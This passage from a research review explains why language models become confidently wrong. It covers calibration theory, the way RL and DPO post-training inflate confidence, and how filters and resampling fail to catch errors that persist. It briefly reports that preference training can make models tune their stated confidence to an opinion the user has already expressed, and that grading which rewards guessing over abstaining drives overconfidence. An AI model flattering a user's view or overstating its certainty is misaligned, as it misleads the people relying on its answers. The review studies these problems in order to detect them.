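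1. **Miscalibration means that a simple correction would lower the loss.** This link has a full proof. The correction takes the most likely meaning, which has total probability $c$, multiplies the probability of every wording of it by $e^{\tau(c)}$, and rescales everything to add up to 1. The function $\tau$ sets how far to raise or lower the confidence at each level. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss. A more general theorem covers models that are nearly calibrated.
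2. **Pretraining removes corrections that are easy to learn.** This is an assumption. An earlier theorem supports a weaker version of it: if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then training somewhat larger networks to minimize the loss leaves little to gain from those corrections. The assumption is fairly modest, because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor.
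3. **The correction is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers.** This link has a partial proof. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start applying the correction before the answer exists.

The third link is easier to see in a formula. Let $g(y_{\leq l})$ be the chance that an answer beginning with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_l$ ends up with the most likely meaning. The corrected probability of the next token is then

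$$\tilde{P}(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x) \propto P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\, g(y_{\leq l})\bigr]$$

To lower a confidence of 70% to 60%, $e^{\tau}$ must be 0.643. Suppose the question asks for a capital city and the most likely meaning is Paris. After rescaling, the first token "Paris" ($g = 1$) drops to 86% of its old probability, while "Rome" ($g = 0$) rises by a third. The first token "The" may lead to either city, and its probability stays the same if it leaves the chance of Paris at 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make these adjustments if it has access to $g$. This shows that the correction is easy to represent, but not that training would find it.

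Together, the three links imply that a pretrained model will be calibrated over meanings if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it cannot identify the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues call the whole chain a conjecture and rely on experiments to support it.

### Testing the theory

The experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and response style. The models came from four families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two datasets contained factual questions and the other two contained mathematics problems.

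The first prediction was that base models, which have had only pretraining, would be calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Nearly all of them were. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, and answering in a single phrase or a full sentence made little difference.

The second prediction was that post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into a chat model, could break this calibration. Much of post-training uses objectives other than the pretraining loss, so the first link no longer applies. Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the pretraining loss to example responses, were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization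 (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour the better of two responses.

Written reasoning was the third case. Before a model works through a hard mathematics problem, it usually cannot predict which answer it will reach, so the condition in the third link fails. Base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. On grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, though it often had only a modest lead. If the most common answer has 60% of the samples and is right 98% of the time, most of the answers that a confidence threshold of 0.8 discards are right. Chat models that reasoned first were also underconfident on the grade-school problems but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

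Underconfidence is compatible with the earlier observation that a model is nearly certain of its answer once it has written "so it must be B", because the two results concern different probabilities. The final token is close to certain given one particular line of reasoning, but the model may reach several conclusions if it writes fresh reasoning 50 times. A filter that uses only the final token's probability could therefore assign 0.99 to an answer that appears in 60% of the samples.

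Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition itself. They trained a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Models whose add-ons predicted this well were also better calibrated. The test is useful because it can predict calibration without the right answers, but the evidence comes from one model family and one set of grade-school problems. The researchers acknowledge that earlier work had made versions of all three predictions, so their contribution is mainly the common explanation.

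### How post-training raises confidence

Rewarding right answers tends to produce overconfidence. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. If the model gives A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, its expected reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1 - q)$, or $0.4 + 0.2q$. This is highest at $q = 1$, so training pushes the model towards giving A every time, whereas the pretraining loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$. Moving from $q = 0.6$ to $q = 1$ can therefore make the model more accurate but less calibrated.

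*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports this pattern in a single training run, which used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. On problems from a 2024 competition, accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The variance of the confidence scores fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, leaving right and wrong answers in a narrower range of scores.

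The training objective seems to matter more than whether a model is trained further. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning gave a calibration error of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning gave 0.135 and 0.809, and DPO behaved much like reinforcement learning. Qwen3 models already go through reinforcement learning before release, so in this case supervised fine-tuning repaired calibration that earlier training had damaged. However, the data included exercises in which the model judged its own answers, so ordinary fine-tuning may not work as well.

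In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions) from that of the chat template (the fixed formatting that marks the user's words and the model's). They compared six base models of 4 to 70 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU.

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
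| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

The paper reports that tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points, roughly tripling the error. The chat template added another 2.7 points to calibration error, so tuning accounts for about five sixths of the total increase. The increase varied widely between models. Tuning and the template together raised calibration error from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B.

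OpenAI had found a similar change in GPT-4 in 2023. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

### How many more wrong answers pass the filter

Higher calibration error doesn't necessarily hurt a filter, because an operator can move the threshold. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect when the threshold stays fixed. They put about 22,000 factual questions to five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and to their instruction-tuned versions. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities and set the threshold at 0.95. The instruction-tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers above the threshold as their base models did. The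 table converts these counts into coverage and retained error.

| Model | Coverage, base | Retained error, base | Coverage, tuned | Retained error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3.9% | 25% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 2.6% | 31% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 2.6% | 25% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 8% | 3.2% | 24% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13% | 3.7% | 40% | 23.5% |

Fewer than 5% of the base models' answers with confidence above 0.95 were wrong, as expected from a calibrated score. The tuned models' error rate above that threshold was two to five times the 5% that calibration would allow. The factor of 10 to 35 is less useful because the tuned models also had two to four times as many answers above the threshold. Raising the threshold would probably lower the tuned models' error rate among the answers kept, but fewer answers would be kept.

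Unlike in the MMLU study, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points after tuning, so there were more wrong answers, but that explains only a small part of the increase. In Mistral-7B, 0.9% of the base model's wrong answers passed the threshold, compared with 10.5% of the tuned model's.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the changed weights (the model's parameters) and only a little to the chat template, but the template's role seems larger in their own counts. In a separate comparison, Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 864 after tuning without the template, and 1,630 with it. The template therefore accounts for about half of the added errors. The same calculation gives about two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. The template's share was much smaller in the MMLU study, perhaps because that study averaged calibration error over single-letter answers,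 while this one counted only free-text answers above a high confidence threshold.

Huang and colleagues also looked at where in the model the confidence appears, using the logit lens, which converts the activity at each layer into the token probabilities the model would have if it stopped there. In Mistral-7B, the logit margin in favour of a wrong answer stayed near zero for about the first 85% of the layers and then grew past 4. If there is only one serious rival, a margin of 4 gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.98. Confident right answers developed in much the same way. Limiting how far DPO could widen these margins reduced the number of confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary DPO.

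Post-training also inflates the confidence that a model states when asked. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options on an MMLU question in turn as the answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. Depending on how the confidence question was worded, the total averaged 198% to 315% when the option appeared as the model's own reply, and 135% to 243% when it appeared in the user's message. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in its own answers, by 8 to 22 points. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* warns that training on human preferences can also lead models to adjust their confidence to match an opinion the user has already expressed.

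### False statements that the training text repeats

A pretrained model learns how often statements appear in its training text, which may differ from how often they are true. If nine out of ten passages that answer a question repeat the same misconception, a model that predicts the text perfectly gives the misconception a probability of 0.9. The calibration argument doesn't rule this out, because shifting the probability towards the truth would increase the loss on that text. For this reason Nakkiran and colleagues expect the misconception questions in TruthfulQA to be an exception to their results.

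Kalai and colleagues list copied falsehoods as one cause of error, under the label "garbage in, garbage out". They cite experiments in which models reproduced errors from their training data, but give no formal analysis. They also note that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. There is good evidence that models copy falsehoods, and it is easy to explain why they do so with high confidence. It is still unclear how many of a current chat model's confident errors come from this source.

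### Questions with too little training data

Kalai and colleagues give a much more precise account of errors about rare facts, focusing on arbitrary ones, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. Their main measure is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an actual answer. If many facts appear only once, there are probably many others that the training text never mentions. Alan Turing used the same reasoning to estimate the total probability of outcomes missing from a sample.

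For $N$ training examples and a singleton rate of $s$, they prove that with probability at least 99% the base model's error rate $E$ satisfies

$$E \geq s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6 \ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration, and $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 if every question asks for a birthday. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the two fractions are about 0.005 and 0.015. A well-calibrated base model must then give false answers at least 18% of the time, even if every statement in its training text is true. A model can avoid this only by being miscalibrated, for example by answering "I don't know" far more often than that answer appears in its training text.

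Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the theorem, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They found no comparable statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once, although models get some of those wrong too. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the later paper. The theorem is strong evidence that some errors are unavoidable under its assumptions, but it does not measure how many of a real model's errors have this cause.

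It also doesn't address *confident* errors. If a calibrated model has no information about someone's birthday, it should spread its probability over all 365 dates and give each about 0.3%, so a confidence filter would easily catch its answer. Kalai and colleagues' own example fits this pattern. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

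High confidence in a rare fact therefore needs another cause, most likely post-training. Huang and colleagues found that base models gave low probabilities to answers about obscure subjects, while tuned models gave some of their invented answers probabilities above 0.95. These confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had 10 to 10,000 views a month.

The way developers grade models adds to the problem. If a right answer earns a point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess never scores worse than an abstention and usually has some chance of scoring higher. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded this way; the tenth might still give more credit to a fair response with errors than to "I don't know". This explains why a model guesses when it could abstain. Guessing alone does not make the model assign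 its answer a high probability, but training that repeatedly rewards the best guess can both encourage guessing and raise the probability of that guess.

### Names that wrongly look familiar

A model may also fail to abstain because it recognizes a name without having learned the fact in question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signs of recognition in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and then in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong.

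They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film title *20 Angry Men*, but not on the correct names.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by strengthening them while putting 100 questions about unknown subjects to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question. The model declined far less often when they removed that feature's direction from its weights. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The effects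 were weaker in the two larger models.

The "unknown" feature appears to work partly by interfering with recall. Some attention heads normally carry facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model had learned about the subject.

In 2025, circuit tracing, which maps how features activate and suppress one another, revealed a similar mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the examples studied, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer, which suggests that recognizing the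 name had helped cause the error.

This is causal evidence, but it is narrow. The Karpathy case is a single naturally occurring error, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline a question about Michael Jordan, so other parts of the model must also be involved.

The experiments also measured whether a model answered or declined, not how probable its answer was. When researchers activated the familiar-name features for an unknown person, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Such an answer might well have a probability low enough for a confidence filter to reject it. False familiarity is therefore a well-supported explanation for some unwarranted answers, but only a plausible one for high confidence in them.

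Ferrando and colleagues found one feature that might help a filter. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, a feature associated with uncertainty was active before the answer began, and it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions the model did not decline. Huang and colleagues found no early sign of confident errors using the logit lens, but the lens shows only which tokens each layer would predict, so it could miss such a signal. However, the AUROC of 0.73 covers errors at all levels of confidence, and the feature may be much less useful for errors that pass a strict confidence threshold.

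## Wrong answers that stay the same when the model is sampled again

Asking a model the same question again draws another answer from the same probability distribution, so a wrong answer with a high probability will usually appear again.

Researchers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes agreement even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so with two possible answers a probability of $p$ becomes

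$$p' = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

The table shows how often 15 samples would all repeat the wrong answer.

| Probability of the wrong answer | Probability at temperature 0.5 | All 15 repeat it, temperature 0.5 | All 15 repeat it, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.9996 | 99% | 74% |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 83% | 21% |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 8% | 0.5% |

A filter with a threshold of 0.95 would reject an answer with a confidence of 0.90, but a rule that accepts any answer on which 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all agree would usually accept it. Unanimous agreement can therefore be a weaker test than an ordinary confidence threshold.

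How often the samples agree also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose the wrong answer has a probability of 0.70 and the model is sampled at temperature 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales them to sum to 1. If a single alternative has the other 0.30, the chance that all 15 samples agree is 8%. If the 0.30 is split evenly among thirty alternatives, squaring almost eliminates them, and the chance rises to 91%.

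In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's samples agree on wrong answers more than independent draws would. They ran five open models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options) and AIME (competition mathematics), with four runs per question and 32 samples per run. For each run, they used the other runs to estimate how often the model gives each answer, then simulated independent draws at those rates. The simulations reproduced nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers for every model on both datasets.

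For GPT-4.1, the simulations reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 samples came from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which collected them from many people's separate runs. Differences between the runs could explain the remaining agreement, so that agreement isn't good evidence that GPT-4.1's samples influence one another.

*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) compared agreement among sampled answers with a score from a single answer, based on the entropy at the first token that carries content. On short factual questions from two datasets, the first-token score had an average AUROC of 0.820 across three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while agreement in meaning over ten samples reached 0.793. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.67. Combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 over the first-token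 score alone and took about eleven times as much computation to generate the answers.

Sampling is more useful when the provider hides the probabilities, or when the model reasons first and may reach a different conclusion each time.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a **self-consistent error** as a wrong answer that the model repeats, in meaning, every time it is sampled. In their experiments, they took the greedy answer, which comes from always choosing the most likely token, and drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same thing as it did, and inconsistent if even one differed.

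Self-consistent errors overlap heavily with confident errors, but the two sets differ because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't require a particular probability. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.70 and many unlikely alternatives can easily qualify as self-consistent, although a strict confidence filter would reject it.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but roughly the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more.

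Suppose a small model makes 400 errors that change when it is sampled again and 100 that stay the same, while a larger model makes 100 of each. The larger model makes 60% fewer errors, but resampling cannot reveal 50% of them, compared with 20% for the small model.

Some of these persistent errors may be faults in the datasets. If a reference answer is wrong or omits an acceptable alternative, a better model will more consistently give an answer that is marked wrong. Tan and colleagues checked 300 of their automatic grades by hand and disagreed with one, but checking the grader may not reveal a bad reference answer. They don't settle what causes the errors, but suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

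Commercial models also repeat some wrong answers in most of their samples. For 77% of the GPQA-Diamond entries in Ding's collection, more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those entries. An exploratory check of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 found similar overconfidence. GPQA-Diamond questions are unusually hard and offer only four options, so the 48% figure is a poor guide to everyday questions.

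### How well other scores detect self-consistent errors

Tan and colleagues next tested whether other methods could find the errors that resampling misses. For each model and dataset, they built one test set whose errors were all inconsistent and another whose errors were all self-consistent. The two sets had equal numbers of errors and equal numbers of right answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B.

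| Method | SciQ, inconsistent | SciQ, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

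Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Its AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two datasets.

Most of this failure comes from how the errors were defined. Tan and colleagues selected errors for which all the samples agreed, so the semantic entropy of these errors will usually be zero. Right answers did not have to meet that condition. Suppose every error and 92% of the right answers have zero entropy. Those right answers tie with the errors, and the other 8% have higher entropy, so they rank as less reliable than the errors. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is half of 0.92, or 0.46. A result below chance is therefore expected here, and it does not mean that semantic entropy ranks answers backwards in ordinary use.

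The same selection makes the task harder for token probability, because answers that the model always repeats tend to have high probabilities. The AUROC of token probability on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.46 to 0.63 across the eight combinations. In the better cases, token probability still carried some information about correctness, but a filter based on it would keep many of these errors.

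The probes did better. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is right from the model's internal activity as it finishes the answer. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same dataset, its AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.75 to 0.86. When they trained it on the other dataset, this fell to 0.69 to 0.79. The model's internal activity therefore contains information about these errors that its output probabilities do not show, but using it requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals. A second model can also help, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

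### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in training as well as in how they answer, so it is hard to isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this by using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without, across five sets of mathematics, science and general exam questions.

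The main measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random, are identical. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a question and $n_a$ of them are answer $a$, that chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

For example, if five wrong answers consist of three 12s and two 15s, $C$ is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4), or 0.4. If all five are 12, $C$ is 1.

Reasoning raised the average of this measure in all ten combinations of model size and dataset. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they got different questions wrong with and without it. But when Althoubi compared only questions that a model had answered wrongly at least twice both with and without reasoning, the measure still rose in all nine combinations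 with enough data.

A reasoning model can make far fewer errors even if a larger share of those that remain repeat when the model is sampled again. Averaged over the ten combinations, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14% with reasoning. Agreement between samples also remained a good general signal of whether an answer was right. For the smaller model on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without.

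Althoubi also reports that high token probability at the answer can become a sign of error when reasoning is on. The evidence is a formula combining six confidence signals, which gave the answer's probability a negative weight for the 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning and a positive weight without it. Agreement, another of the six signals, may already account for the useful information in the probability, so the negative weight doesn't show that probability alone would rank wrong answers above correct ones.

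### Wrong answers to questions the model can get right

A model may repeat a wrong answer because it never learned the right one, or it may be able to give the right answer but fail to with a particular prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these cases, building on the earlier *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025). They mainly tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, without supplying any source text.

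The researchers first tested whether a model "knows" each answer. The prompt contained three example questions with answers, followed by the question being tested. They collected one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5, and classed the fact as known if all six matched the reference answer and unknown if none did. They classed about 66% of the answers on TriviaQA and 31% on Natural Questions as known, and set aside the 3–5% of questions with mixed results.

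The low temperature helps explain why so few results were mixed. If the right answer has a probability of 0.8 and the only wrong answer has 0.2, sampling at temperature 0.5 raises the right answer's probability to 0.94. The greedy answer is right, and all five samples match it 74% of the time. A "known" fact may therefore still have a fairly likely wrong answer, and a different prompt might make that answer the most likely one.

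Simhi and colleagues then asked the models about the known facts using other prompts and recorded the greedy answer. Some prompts requested accuracy, while others used a chatty persona or an ordinary request for help. A less neutral prompt, written with deliberate typing errors, described two students who only needed to pass a test. Depending on the model and prompt, the models got 4–6% of the known facts wrong on TriviaQA and 7–14% on Natural Questions.

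Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Mistral correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean with the standard prompt, but answered "Pacific Ocean" when the prompt asked for replies grounded in facts and precision.

Some of the errors may come from having fewer worked examples in the prompt rather than from the added instruction. The knowledge test included three examples, but the later prompts had only one. In a separate check, removing all the examples lowered the agreement between knowledge labels to about 80%, compared with an average of 92–94% across all the settings tested.

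Errors on known facts are also a small part of the total. On TriviaQA, 30.6% of the answers were unknown to Llama and 66.0% were known. With the ordinary prompts, it got about 5.2% of the known ones wrong, or 3.4% of all questions. If it also got all the unknown ones wrong, about one error in ten was on a known fact. The same calculation gives about one in twenty on Natural Questions.

### High-certainty errors on known facts

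Simhi and colleagues combined knowledge with certainty to classify errors into four groups:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Known fact** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Unknown fact** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They measured certainty by the first answer token's probability, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from errors in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts had certainty above the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

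Mistral gave wrong answers on about 5% of the TriviaQA facts it knew, and about 18% of those errors had high certainty by the probability measure. High-certainty errors therefore affected roughly 1% of the known facts, compared with about 4% on Natural Questions.

"High certainty" here can mean a probability well below a strict filter's threshold. In an earlier experiment by Simhi and colleagues, the threshold for base Mistral was 0.5, and the published examples from base models include an error at 0.31. Many such answers would fail a threshold of 0.95. The problem is more serious in chat models. About 20% of base Mistral's errors on known facts had a probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the chat version's were above 0.9.

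The problem persisted in a larger model. When Gemma 2 27B made errors on known facts, its certainty was similar to or slightly higher than that of the 9-billion-parameter version.

### Using steering to test the classification

Simhi and colleagues checked their distinction between known and unknown facts by steering the models, which means adding a fixed vector to their internal activity as they answer. They averaged the activity for a set of right answers, $F$, and for a set of errors, $H$, then changed the activity $E$ on a new question to

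$$E' = E + \alpha(F - H)$$

They set $\alpha$, the strength of the change, to 5 and applied it to the 48 attention heads that best separated right answers from errors. The steering vector is the same for every question, so it cannot supply a missing fact such as the location of the Java Trench. If steering produces the right answer, the model probably already had some information about it.

On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts and 5–7% of those on unknown facts. On Natural Questions, it corrected 7–23% and 2–7%, respectively. It also made the models lose up to 7% of their right answers.

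The difference supports sorting errors into groups, but it is weak evidence about any single answer, because most errors on known facts remained wrong after steering and some on unknown facts became right. The result may also have a simpler explanation. A fact counts as known if the model strongly preferred the right answer under another prompt, so that answer may still be a close second when the model gets the question wrong. A small change could then make it the top answer, even if the model had no separate store of knowledge that it was ignoring.

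### When is it fair to say that the model knows the answer?

Whether a model is described as having a fact depends on how many ways of asking must produce the right answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) class a fact as *encoded* if the model usually supplies it in at least one context resembling the Wikipedia article it came from, and as *known* only if the model usually answers each of four test questions correctly. Two of the questions ask for one part of the fact, and the other two reverse the relation and ask for the other part.

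By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but could not reliably recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Across the 13 models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not know directly. So even models much larger than the ones Simhi and colleagues used often fail to recall facts they have encoded. Calderon and colleagues did not measure how confident the wrong answers were, so their results don't show how many would pass a filter.

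The knowledge test in *HACK* requires repeated success with one prompt, so it is closer to the weaker claim. A model that says "Indian Ocean" when given three examples and "Pacific Ocean" when asked to be accurate can recall the fact in some contexts, but does not know it in the stronger sense. It is safer to say that the model can produce the right answer than that it knows the answer, because "knows" may suggest that the model recognized its reply as false.

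Some answers marked wrong may be right. In their earlier paper, Simhi and colleagues list six examples of high-certainty errors, and at least two of the model's answers are defensible. One question asks for a measure of the number of species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", but the model's "species richness" is the more exact term. Another asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. June Lockhart played her in the original series and Molly Parker in the remake, but only Lockhart counted as right.

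Bad labels matter more among confident errors than among errors in general. *HACK* manually checked 40 answers that the automatic comparison had marked wrong and found one acceptable. At that rate (2.5%), 1,000 apparent errors would include 25 acceptable answers. If 200 of the 1,000 had high certainty and all 25 were in that group, they would make up 12.5% of it. One case in 40 is too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows why the reference answers for the most confident errors should be checked by hand.

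### How high-certainty errors persist across prompts

Simhi and colleagues compared the high-certainty errors that a model made under different everyday prompts. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of questions in both sets by the number in either set. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by probability, the average similarity was 26–41% across six models, compared with 5–14% for random subsets of the same size drawn from the errors on known facts.

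For sets of equal size, a similarity of 26% means that about 41% of the questions in each set are also in the other, and a similarity of 41% means that about 58% are. Roughly half of the high-certainty errors therefore recurred with high certainty under another prompt. The similarity was lower, at 13–27%, when the researchers used semantic entropy. These figures measure overlap in questions, not answers, so the model may sometimes have given a different wrong answer the second time.

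High certainty only partly explains why these errors persist. The researchers also compared the *least* certain errors under two of the prompts. In the base models, their similarity was 18–29%, not far below the 21–35% for high-certainty errors. The gap was wider in the chat models, at 10–19% against 18–36%. Models seem to get some questions wrong under many prompts however certain they are, and high certainty adds to this tendency, especially after chat training.

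Methods that withhold uncertain answers had trouble catching these errors, as expected, since Simhi and colleagues had selected them for high certainty. In the earlier paper, counting distinct answers among repeated samples missed more errors than using the first token's probability. In *HACK*, prompts that encouraged caution or self-checking did worst on the high-certainty errors, followed by methods based on certainty. Probes did best, performing almost as well on this group as they did overall. Training the probe on more high-certainty errors improved the result by 1–5%, but it still missed many errors.

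### Which errors a fragility test would also miss

When a model makes a high-certainty error on a known fact, at least one change of prompt corrects the error, because the model gave the right answer in the knowledge test, but the same error can persist through many other changes.

Suppose a question has one right answer and one plausible wrong answer. With the three-example prompt, the right answer's logit is 3 higher, so its probability is 0.95. Adding a chatty introduction changes the difference by 6, so the wrong answer's logit is now 3 higher and its probability is 0.95. If rewording the question changes that difference by at most 1, the wrong answer's probability stays between 0.88 and 0.98. The wrong answer therefore remains the most likely one however the question is reworded, although removing the introduction would correct it. Sampling again uses the same prompt, so it cannot reveal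 that the introduction caused the error.

A fragility test can catch such an error only if it changes whatever caused the error. For example, an application may put the same instructions before every question. If those instructions trigger the error, the wrong answer may not change at all when a test rewords only the user's question. Tests that reword or add to the prompt are more likely to catch the error if they also vary the fixed instructions and the worked examples.

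Errors on unknown facts are harder to catch this way. If no available prompt produces the right answer, a change can expose the error only by lowering its probability or producing a different wrong answer. A vague guess may well change, but a misconception that the training text repeated in many forms probably won't. It may also survive changes to the model's internals if several parts of the model support it. Simhi and colleagues did not measure how many errors on unknown facts had high certainty, but unknown facts accounted for most of the errors in their tests, so this group could easily be larger than the group of high-certainty errors on known facts.

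## What changing the prompt shows about an answer

A prompt test checks whether a model gives the same answer when a question is put to it in different forms. Unlike sampling again from the same prompt, it can reveal an error that the prompt itself causes. Both methods need only the text of the answers.

### How a prompt test works

1. Choose changes that leave the right answer as it was, such as rewording the question, reordering the options, adding typing errors or inserting irrelevant text.
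2. Put each version to the model separately.
3. Group the answers that mean the same. For multiple-choice questions, this means comparing the content of the chosen options, because reordering changes their letters.
4. Score how much the answers disagree.

If a model gives no usable answer, *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) counts that as disagreement, because two failures to answer would otherwise look like a consistent result.

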